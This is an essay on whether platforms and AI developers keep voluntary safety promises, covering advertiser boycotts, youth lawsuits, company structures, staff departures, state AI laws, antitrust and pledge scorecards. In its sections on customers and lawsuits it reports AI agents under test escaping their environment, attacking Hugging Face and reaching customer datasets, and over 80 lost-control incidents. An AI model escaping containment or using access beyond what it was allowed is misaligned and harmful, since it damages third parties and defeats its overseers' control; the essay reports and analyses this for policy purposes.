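Advertisers could punish platforms on the public's behalf if they are the customers who matter most, but Facebook's revenue kept growing through a large boycott in 2020. That July, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hate speech. Facebook had over 8 million advertisers, and its 100 largest brands provided only about 6% of its revenue. Zuckerberg told staff he expected the advertisers back soon, and revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier.

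Twitter depended more on large brands, so it lost much more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the average price of a thousand ad views on X fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. They consider this anecdotal evidence that advertisers don't respond very strongly to toxic content. But prices can recover while sales remain low, so these figures don't show that X regained its old business.

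Advertisers also have a narrower interest than the public. A soap company doesn't want its advertisement next to a racist post, but a platform can move the advertisement and leave the post up, which makes the people the post endangers no safer.

Advertisers would have more influence if they acted together. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which wrote common definitions of content that its members might not want to fund. X sued the federation and several members in August 2024, alleging an illegal boycott. Within days the federation closed the alliance, saying that the lawsuit had drained its limited resources. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2026.

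The American government has also discouraged advertisers from acting together against platforms. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission approved a merger of two large advertising agencies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that they not coordinate to steer money away from publishers over their political views. Like the chemical association, which couldn't freely punish its members, advertisers face antitrust law when they jointly punish a platform. An advertiser can still leave on its own, but losing one advertiser has little effect on a large platform.

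### Young users in court

Lawsuits on behalf of young people have begun to change the penalty platforms face. The plaintiffs' lawyers have tried to avoid Section 230 by challenging the platforms' design, such as endless feeds, rather than the posts.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer-protection law, including by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. As with the restaurant that called itself plastic-free, the legal trouble came from misleading the public rather than from breaking a voluntary promise.

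The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded her $6 million in total. Both companies said they would appeal. Makers of AI chatbots now face similar suits.

The New Mexico penalty equals about 16 hours of Meta's revenue, so by itself it gives the company little reason to change a profitable design. The Los Angeles award matters more as a precedent, because thousands of similar claims are pending. If 2,000 of them each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion, although many would probably fail or settle for less.

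These cases help people who use the platforms, but outsiders have fared worse. In 2023 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim against Twitter, Facebook and Google by relatives of a man killed by a terrorist in an Istanbul nightclub. The relatives argued that the companies had helped Islamic State by letting it use their services, but the court held that this wasn't enough to make the companies liable.

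### The case for self-regulation

Moderation differs from cutting pollution because removing too much also does harm. YouTube's algorithms deleted records of human rights abuses in Syria's civil war, for example. If a government punishes companies for leaving posts up but not for taking them down, the companies will probably delete lawful posts to be safe. A government could also use the same power against its critics.

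In *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon* (Harvard Law Review Forum, 2023), Minow and Minow argue that because of these dangers and deadlock in Congress, companies should regulate themselves through industry bodies. They cite a survey in which 47% of Americans preferred independent boards to review platforms' content decisions, while 18% preferred the companies and 5% the federal government.

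Their main model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that licenses and audits American securities dealers. It can draw on expertise that a government might lack. But most dealers who serve the public must belong to it by law, and the SEC can review its disciplinary decisions. A dealer who dislikes its rules can't leave and keep trading, whereas X could leave the disinformation code and keep operating.

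*Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, by Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, similarly concludes from the history of films, video games, broadcast advertising and airline booking systems that self-regulation works best when companies also face a credible threat of government regulation. The paper describes its sample as small and exploratory. Europe's hate-speech code fits this conclusion, since the companies improved most when new laws seemed likely.

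They also argue that platforms should protect users' trust because it is a common resource they all depend on. This is less convincing given their own evidence that some platforms' revenues and profits kept soaring while their reputations suffered, which suggests that users can distrust a platform and keep using it. People may stay because their friends are there or because the rivals look no better.

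Political threats can also discourage moderation, as Meta found. In December 2025 the American government barred Breton from entering the country, along with the leaders of HateAid, a German group that had helped check the platforms in 2022. The government accused them of trying to censor Americans. A company with users in both America and Europe may therefore face penalties in one for keeping a promise that the other requires it to keep.

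### The three kinds of promise compared

| Condition | Removing illegal hate speech in Europe | Limiting disinformation | Protecting young users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing relationship | Strong with advertisers, absent with many victims | Strong with advertisers, absent with many victims | Strong, but the company gains from heavy use |
| Detection | Good in test weeks, poor otherwise | Poor: people disagree about what counts | Poor until lawsuits brought out internal documents |
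| Attribution | Easy for a post, hard for an attack offline | Easy for a post, hard for its effects | Hard: distress has many causes |
| Cost to the company | Low at first, higher under the DSA | Very low until July 2025, uncertain since | Low until 2026, now rising |
| No advantage to rivals | Partly met: the main platforms signed | Not met after X left | Not met: a less absorbing app loses users |

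Detection scores badly even though anyone can look at the posts. A user who finds a hateful post can't tell how many people the platform showed it to, whether it chose them because they were likely to react, or how many similar posts it removed. Only the company knows these things, unless it has to tell an auditor or a court, or researchers find another way to get the data, such as a browser extension.

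## The incentives of AI developers today

Social media platforms earn most of their money from advertising, but AI developers earn much of theirs from people and companies that pay to use their models. These customers can leave, so a developer has a stronger reason to look after them than Facebook has to look after its users. That incentive does little to protect people who aren't customers. Whether a developer takes care not to harm them depends on its rivals and investors, its governance, its staff, the courts, and possibly its managers' fear of dying in a disaster they caused.

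### Customers

Anthropic had to publish details about its customers when it prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that by the end of September more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 of them more than $10 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before.

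A customer whose spending grows that fast is very valuable to keep, and it would notice most failures quickly because its staff use the model every day. A developer would therefore try to avoid failures that hurt its customers even if no law required it to.

Customers have much less reason to punish harm to other people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its service. That meant few of its customers had a selfish reason to leave. Hugging Face bore the damage, which included the agents gaining access to five of its own customers' datasets.

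A customer can punish a developer for limiting how its models are used. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one court largely sided with Anthropic in August but that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

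Like Trump's threats against Meta, this penalty made keeping a limit more expensive than dropping it. Anthropic kept the limit, which is some evidence that its managers will accept a loss on principle. The evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know how much the refusal pleased its staff and other customers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August that the industry faces "a crisis of trust" that it can end only by delivering real benefits, such as curing cancer (Willison, 2026). A cure would help people who have never used an AI model and show that the company was competent, but it wouldn't show that the company would hold back a profitable model that was unsafe.

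### Rivals and investors

Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had rented $5.0 billion of expensive computing power at short notice. The loss also included $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, it made an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

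OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). In December, Fortune put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

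A company losing that much has to keep raising money from investors. If it couldn't, its reputation would soon be worthless, so the risk of failure lowers δ, the weight it gives to next year's money. It may then break a promise that a more secure company with equally honest managers would keep.

Anthropic is further from failure and could survive a bad year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In November it raised about $91.6 billion before fees by selling about 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026; Anthropic's closing announcement, 2026).

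But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A developer that delays a model still has to pay for its data centres, so these commitments increase G, the gain from launching on time.

Competition also pushes prices down. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The loss is small so far, at about 3.5% of revenue, but it would grow if the leading models became harder to tell apart. In Klein and Leffler's model, lower profit margins give a company less reason to protect its reputation.

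Customers also move quickly when a rival has a better model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed Anthropic's slower growth partly to users who disliked several of its models while OpenAI's impressed them. He concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A company with plenty of cash can evidently show some restraint on its own, but the delay is weaker evidence of what a company would do if it were short of money or falling behind.

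Developers may also come to believe that a single contest will decide their future. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's central plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. A developer that believes the first company to reach that point will stay ahead for good has little reason to care about its reputation in five years.

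### Company structure

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted unusual structures to reduce the influence of profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that balance. Someone harmed by a model would have to sue under other laws.

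Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted help balancing profit and public benefit when its decisions would "reach far beyond Anthropic". A board should find it easier to delay a launch if most of its directors were chosen by people who don't profit from it.

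A large enough majority of stockholders can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The three lawyers, who helped design the trust, call this a failsafe for stockholders. Critics had already complained, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that Anthropic had not published the details. The trust agreement was still not public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

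At that time the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant. The six sitting directors could therefore split three against three, and the chief executive could break the tie. The trustees could have filled the seat, but until they did, the directors they had chosen could not outvote the others.

The trustees also depend on the company for information, and the company may withhold some, such as confidential customer data. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees might judge honestly and still miss a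 technical danger that a company researcher would notice.

When Anthropic listed its shares, its seven founders received one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the share was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The founders can therefore accept a loss for safety without investors replacing them. Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as also letting them overrule the trust if the employees join them.

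This weakens the pressure from investors but makes the founders' own motives matter more. Zuckerberg also has voting control of Meta, and he used it to drop the company's fact-checkers in America when the political situation changed. The public has to judge whether Anthropic's founders would act differently, and Hardin thought people are badly placed to make that kind of judgement about strangers. The special share disappears once fewer than three founders remain, and the trust would then have much more power.

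OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it set up a business in 2019 to raise money, it capped the returns of investors and employees and left the nonprofit in control. In late 2024 it announced plans to change this structure, and in April 2025 a group of AI researchers and legal and financial experts, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation without profit caps, but the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors and received a stake of about 26%.

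Under terms agreed with the Delaware attorney general, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. A foundation committee can stop a release. On paper, these duties are stricter than Anthropic's. But the foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so a delay that lowered their price would leave it less to spend on charity, a conflict that Anthropic's trustees do not have.

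Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, warns against judging either company by its formal rules. He argues that people who control what a company needs, such as money, computing power or expertise, can influence it without holding any votes. Even trustees who want only the public good may give in to them if the company would otherwise fail.

OpenAI's board ran into this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had full legal power to do so, but Microsoft, which funded OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

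Google might have more influence over Anthropic as a supplier than as a shareholder. Its Anthropic shares carry almost no votes, but Anthropic has agreed to buy about $121.3 billion of cloud computing from it. If Google slowed deliveries, Anthropic would suffer far more than if Google voted against it at a shareholders' meeting. Google also depends on Anthropic as a huge customer, but Google makes competing models.

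Weiss is sceptical about profit caps as well. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to technology or to sell them computing power, and a cap on dividends or share gains doesn't limit those benefits. A cap may even make investors less patient, because they have less reason to give up money now for stricter safety standards if they can't share in the later gains.

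He also thinks that special legal forms add little, because directors of an ordinary company can already put safety first if they can plausibly say that it serves shareholders in the long run. Courts rarely second-guess them. This is a good reason not to treat the words "public benefit" as a guarantee. Structure still matters, since a board that wants to delay a launch can do so more easily if investors can't dismiss it. But while structure can protect managers who already want to keep a promise, it does little to motivate those who don't.

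### Staff

A developer's employees know about tests that it hasn't published and warnings that managers have ignored, so they can make a breach of its safety commitments much easier to detect. They can also leave, and because developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers, losing them is expensive.

Several employees left AI developers in the autumn of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

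On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

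Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, and companies do need rules about confidential information. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the matter had already had that effect. If ten employees know about a broken promise and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 3%, that drops to 26%.

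The day before OpenAI announced the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Leaving withdraws talent from a developer and warns the public that something is wrong, but it also removes the people most likely to object from inside. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman noted that the customers or members who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation hears fewer complaints. A resignation probably does most good when the person can explain it publicly and colleagues who share the concern stay.

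Employees who own shares gain from a successful launch, so they have a financial reason to keep quiet about problems. But after a stock-market listing they can sell the shares more easily, and an employee with several million dollars can afford to resign. Anthropic has also given its employees a class of shares that carry votes on certain limited matters.

Staff may become a weaker check on a developer as AI does more of their work. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If fifty people now run a project that once needed five hundred, fewer people will know when something goes wrong, and the company can more easily replace those who object.

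### Lawsuits and state laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community, such as a factory polluting a river. The nuisance claim could benefit people who have never used ChatGPT, because the state is acting for them.

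Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports about the incident.

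The state also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the foundation and the company. If a court counted about 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication with the public as a separate violation. If the court found that OpenAI had misled a million subscribers, the penalty would be $5 billion, or about five weeks of revenue. Nobody can predict which figure is closer, but a large, uncertain penalty can still worry a company's lawyers.

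The investigation has already made undisclosed incidents easier to detect. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An attorney general can subpoena information that journalists and customers can't get. But a developer that publishes many incidents may look more dangerous than one that publishes none, and so attract the lawsuits. States can reduce this risk by punishing concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

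Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and eight others did in October. The October suits, described in Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages. The suits mainly concern harm to users, so they give OpenAI another reason to avoid a kind of carelessness that customers already had some reason to punish.

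Three states have also passed laws for large AI developers:

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

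New York's law applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework. This attaches a legal penalty to a promise that used to be voluntary, although the developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

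Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Whether a $1 million fine deters a developer depends on what the developer would gain by breaking the law. If a safety report costs $300,000 to write and the state has a 50% chance of noticing that it is missing, the expected fine is $500,000, so publishing is cheaper. But if the report contains a finding that would cost the company a $20 million contract, the fine is too small to deter the company from withholding the report.

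A $1 million fine is far too small to enforce a promise to delay a model. If a three-month delay would cost the developer $1.5 billion, even a certain fine of that size is less than a tenth of one percent of the gain from breaking the promise. With a 50% chance of detection and no other penalty, the fine would have to be $3 billion to cancel that gain. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because it allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

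The state laws may do more by bringing out information than by imposing fines. Whistleblower protection makes employees more willing to report a breach, and a published framework lets a court compare the company's conduct with its own written precautions. In a negligence case, ignoring those precautions would look bad to a jury. Anthropic's listing also lets shareholders sue if the company misleads them about a serious risk and the shares then fall. They would claim their own losses, which might be much smaller or larger than the harm to the public.

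Any court could also collect only a limited amount. Anthropic's shares were worth something like $1.4 trillion at their sale price, so it could pay for almost any ordinary accident. But after a major catastrophe the shares would be worth far less, and the victims might find little to collect. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover such an event. The company is far richer than Shavell's electric utility, but the worst harms it could cause are larger in proportion.

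### Antitrust

A developer that delays a release alone loses customers to its rivals. Developers could reduce this loss by agreeing to delay together, but American antitrust law makes that risky because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. A promise by the leading firms to release products more slowly closely resembles such an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers will have to show there was an agreement, since companies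 may independently say or do similar things.

A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it couldn't justify the agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers that agreed to a joint delay would probably face the same objection, although narrower cooperation, such as sharing information about security flaws, is much easier to defend.

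Suspicion of such agreements is justified, because companies could agree to delay products in the name of safety and use the time to raise prices or keep smaller firms out. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that required every developer to meet the same safety standard before release would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Until governments pass one, antitrust law helps prevent promises to stop from meeting the fifth condition, no advantage to rivals.

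### Whether developers would die too

Passengers take some comfort from knowing that the pilot is on the plane. People sometimes make a similar argument about AI developers, and it runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone.
2. The people who run AI developers, and their families, would die with the rest.
3. They want to live more than they want to be richer.
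4. They understand the danger and can reduce it by being careful.
5. They will therefore be careful, even if nobody is watching.

If the argument works, it solves the hardest part of the problem. Developers would protect everyone by protecting themselves, like Hardin's two drivers on the narrow road. The public wouldn't need to detect a breach or prove who was responsible, and no court would have to collect damages.

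The argument covers only harms that would reach the developer's managers. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals in another country, or an epidemic that mostly kills people without good medical care, wouldn't meet the second premise. The managers could escape these harms, like the driver of the forty-tonne lorry.

An AI developer's managers may think the risk of even an extinction-level catastrophe is small. Bankers with large personal stakes in 2007 still bought mortgage securities because they didn't believe house prices would collapse. A pilot who badly wants to live can also be tired or wrong about the weather, so aviation authorities limit flying hours and inspect aircraft.

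A defender can answer that AI developers, unlike most bankers before the crisis, often talk about the danger. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But someone who believes that estimate and continues to build AI has evidently not been stopped by the fear of death.

One reason developers build AI they consider dangerous may be that they expect a rival to build it anyway. Suppose a manager thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if only her rivals develop advanced AI, and 18% if her more careful company also takes part. By her estimate, joining the race makes catastrophe less likely. Her rivals may reason the same way about their own companies, but they can't all be the most careful. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding teams to a race increases the danger,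 so each company could believe it was reducing the risk while together they increased it.

The reply is that people who race only because others do should want a rule that stops everyone. The fear of a shared catastrophe might then have little effect on what a company does alone but a large effect on what it asks governments to do, which outsiders can check. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver fits this explanation. A company would be harder to believe if it blamed its rivals for its speed but lobbied against limits that would bind them.

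Managers might also accept the risk because they could personally gain a lot from advanced AI. An executive might expect to live another 30 years, or another 90 if AI cures the diseases of old age. If she cares only about the length of her own life, she should accept any risk of immediate death below two in three for that chance. Other people may want the same bargain, but many would not, and nobody has asked them. Her calculation also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet.

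The most serious weakness in these incentives appears in small decisions, and it is the same one found in any company that doesn't pay for the harm it does. Each of Anthropic's founders holds about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that wealth. Suppose that skipping a test would raise the share price by 1% and add one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe that killed everyone. A founder would gain about $40 million after donations. If she weighed only her own money against her own life, she would refuse only if she valued her life at $400 billion or more. The expected number of deaths worldwide from the same decision would be about 800,000.

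This calculation is unfair to real people in some ways. Another $40 million probably matters little to someone with billions, and most founders also care about their children and about strangers. But caring about strangers is a moral motive, so a defender who appeals to it can no longer claim that self-interest is enough. Fear of dying along with everyone else probably makes developers take extreme risks more seriously than chemical companies took their neighbours' illnesses. But that fear alone is too weak to justify trusting a promise to stop, particularly when each shortcut adds only a little danger.

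### Harms and conditions compared

| Harm | Continuing relationship | Detection | Attribution | Cost to the company | No advantage to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable service or a leak of a customer's data | Strong | Good: the customer notices | Easy | High: lost contracts | Met: reliability wins customers |
| Injury to users, including children | Moderate: each user pays little | Poor until lawsuits bring out records | Hard: distress has many causes | Rising, with state and private suits | Partly met: suits target several firms |
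| AI agents attack another company | Weak | Good for the victim, poor for near misses | Fairly easy with the developer's logs | Uncertain until California's case ends | Not met: tighter testing slows a firm down |
| Criminals use a model to attack the public | None with most victims | Good for the attack, poor for the model's part in it | Hard | Low unless a court finds negligence | Not met: strict filters annoy customers |
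| A catastrophe that kills nearly everyone | Ends for everyone | Too late to matter | Nobody left to prove it | Total, but managers may discount it | Not met without a rule for all |

The entries for attacks on other companies could change soonest. If California wins large penalties and a court order, developers will have a financial reason to prevent their agents from harming firms that aren't their customers. If the court imposes only a few hundred thousand dollars in penalties, rival developers will learn they can treat such incidents as a minor cost of testing.

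## How AI developers have kept their safety commitments

AI developers have been making safety promises since 2023, long enough to compare their conduct with what their incentives would lead us to expect. Based on these incentives, a company should keep an easy promise if outsiders would notice and punish a breach, but it should tend to abandon a burdensome one, especially if nobody outside would find out.

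| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Who would notice a breach | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Low | Anyone who looks | Kept |
| Publish the results of safety tests | Moderate | Anyone if the report is missing, few if it is incomplete | Kept in part |
| Give a fifth of computing power to safety research | High | Staff | Broken |
| Stop work on a model that lacks adequate safeguards | Very high | Staff and perhaps outside evaluators | Broken or withdrawn |
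| Tell others promptly about serious incidents | Low at first, but bad publicity may follow | The victim, perhaps | Kept when the victim already knows |

### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had used outside red-teamers. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

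The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nine others scored between 37% and 53%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
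| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Guard model weights | 17% or 23% |

The figure for marking AI-made content is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%. The last row has two values because the paper lists Palantir's score for guarding its model weights as both 0% and 100%.

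The scores for publishing reports fit the prediction fairly well. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also advertises the models, but only five published safety evaluations.

The low score for guarding weights seems to contradict the theory, since companies have a strong selfish reason to prevent theft. But explaining defences in public may help thieves, so a careful company could score zero by keeping quiet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Apart from their commitment to public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did.

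The method can also score companies too highly. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores don't measure what the promises changed, because some companies would have tested their models and published reports anyway. The study also doesn't cover the most expensive kind of promise, a promise to halt, because the 2023 commitments don't include one.

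The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and broader. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Readers may therefore want to discount the grades somewhat, but not the index's record of what each company has published.

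### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories committed to publishing safety frameworks by the French summit in February 2025. Such frameworks take little effort to write, and anyone can check whether they exist. Yet *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that about nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then had not published one. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, or from Mistral.

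This goes against the simplest version of the prediction. A visible breach hurts a company only if the people who see it can respond. Missing the deadline carried no penalty, and Z.ai's customers probably didn't choose it for its record on the promise it made at the Seoul summit, so even a small saving was enough reason to break that promise.

Mistral may have a framework that the public can't read, because it signed a European code of practice that requires companies to send one to EU regulators. When Axios asked about its poor grade, Mistral said the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. That is a reasonable argument about how to make AI safe, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised.

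Twelve companies have published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare these with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that this is a demanding standard for a young industry. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is due to companies' own choices.

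The Seoul signatories had also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, or would take them "as appropriate". Such a framework, even if published on time, adds few limits on what a company can do.

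AI developers have kept their promises to pause less well than their other safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. These four companies have the highest grades, so the retreat isn't limited to the least careful developers.

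### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had obtained by then on the problem, spread over four years. Computing power was scarce, and any chips the researchers used were unavailable for training or running products.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised 20%. His half-dozen sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly rejected the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders had resigned. One of the two, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

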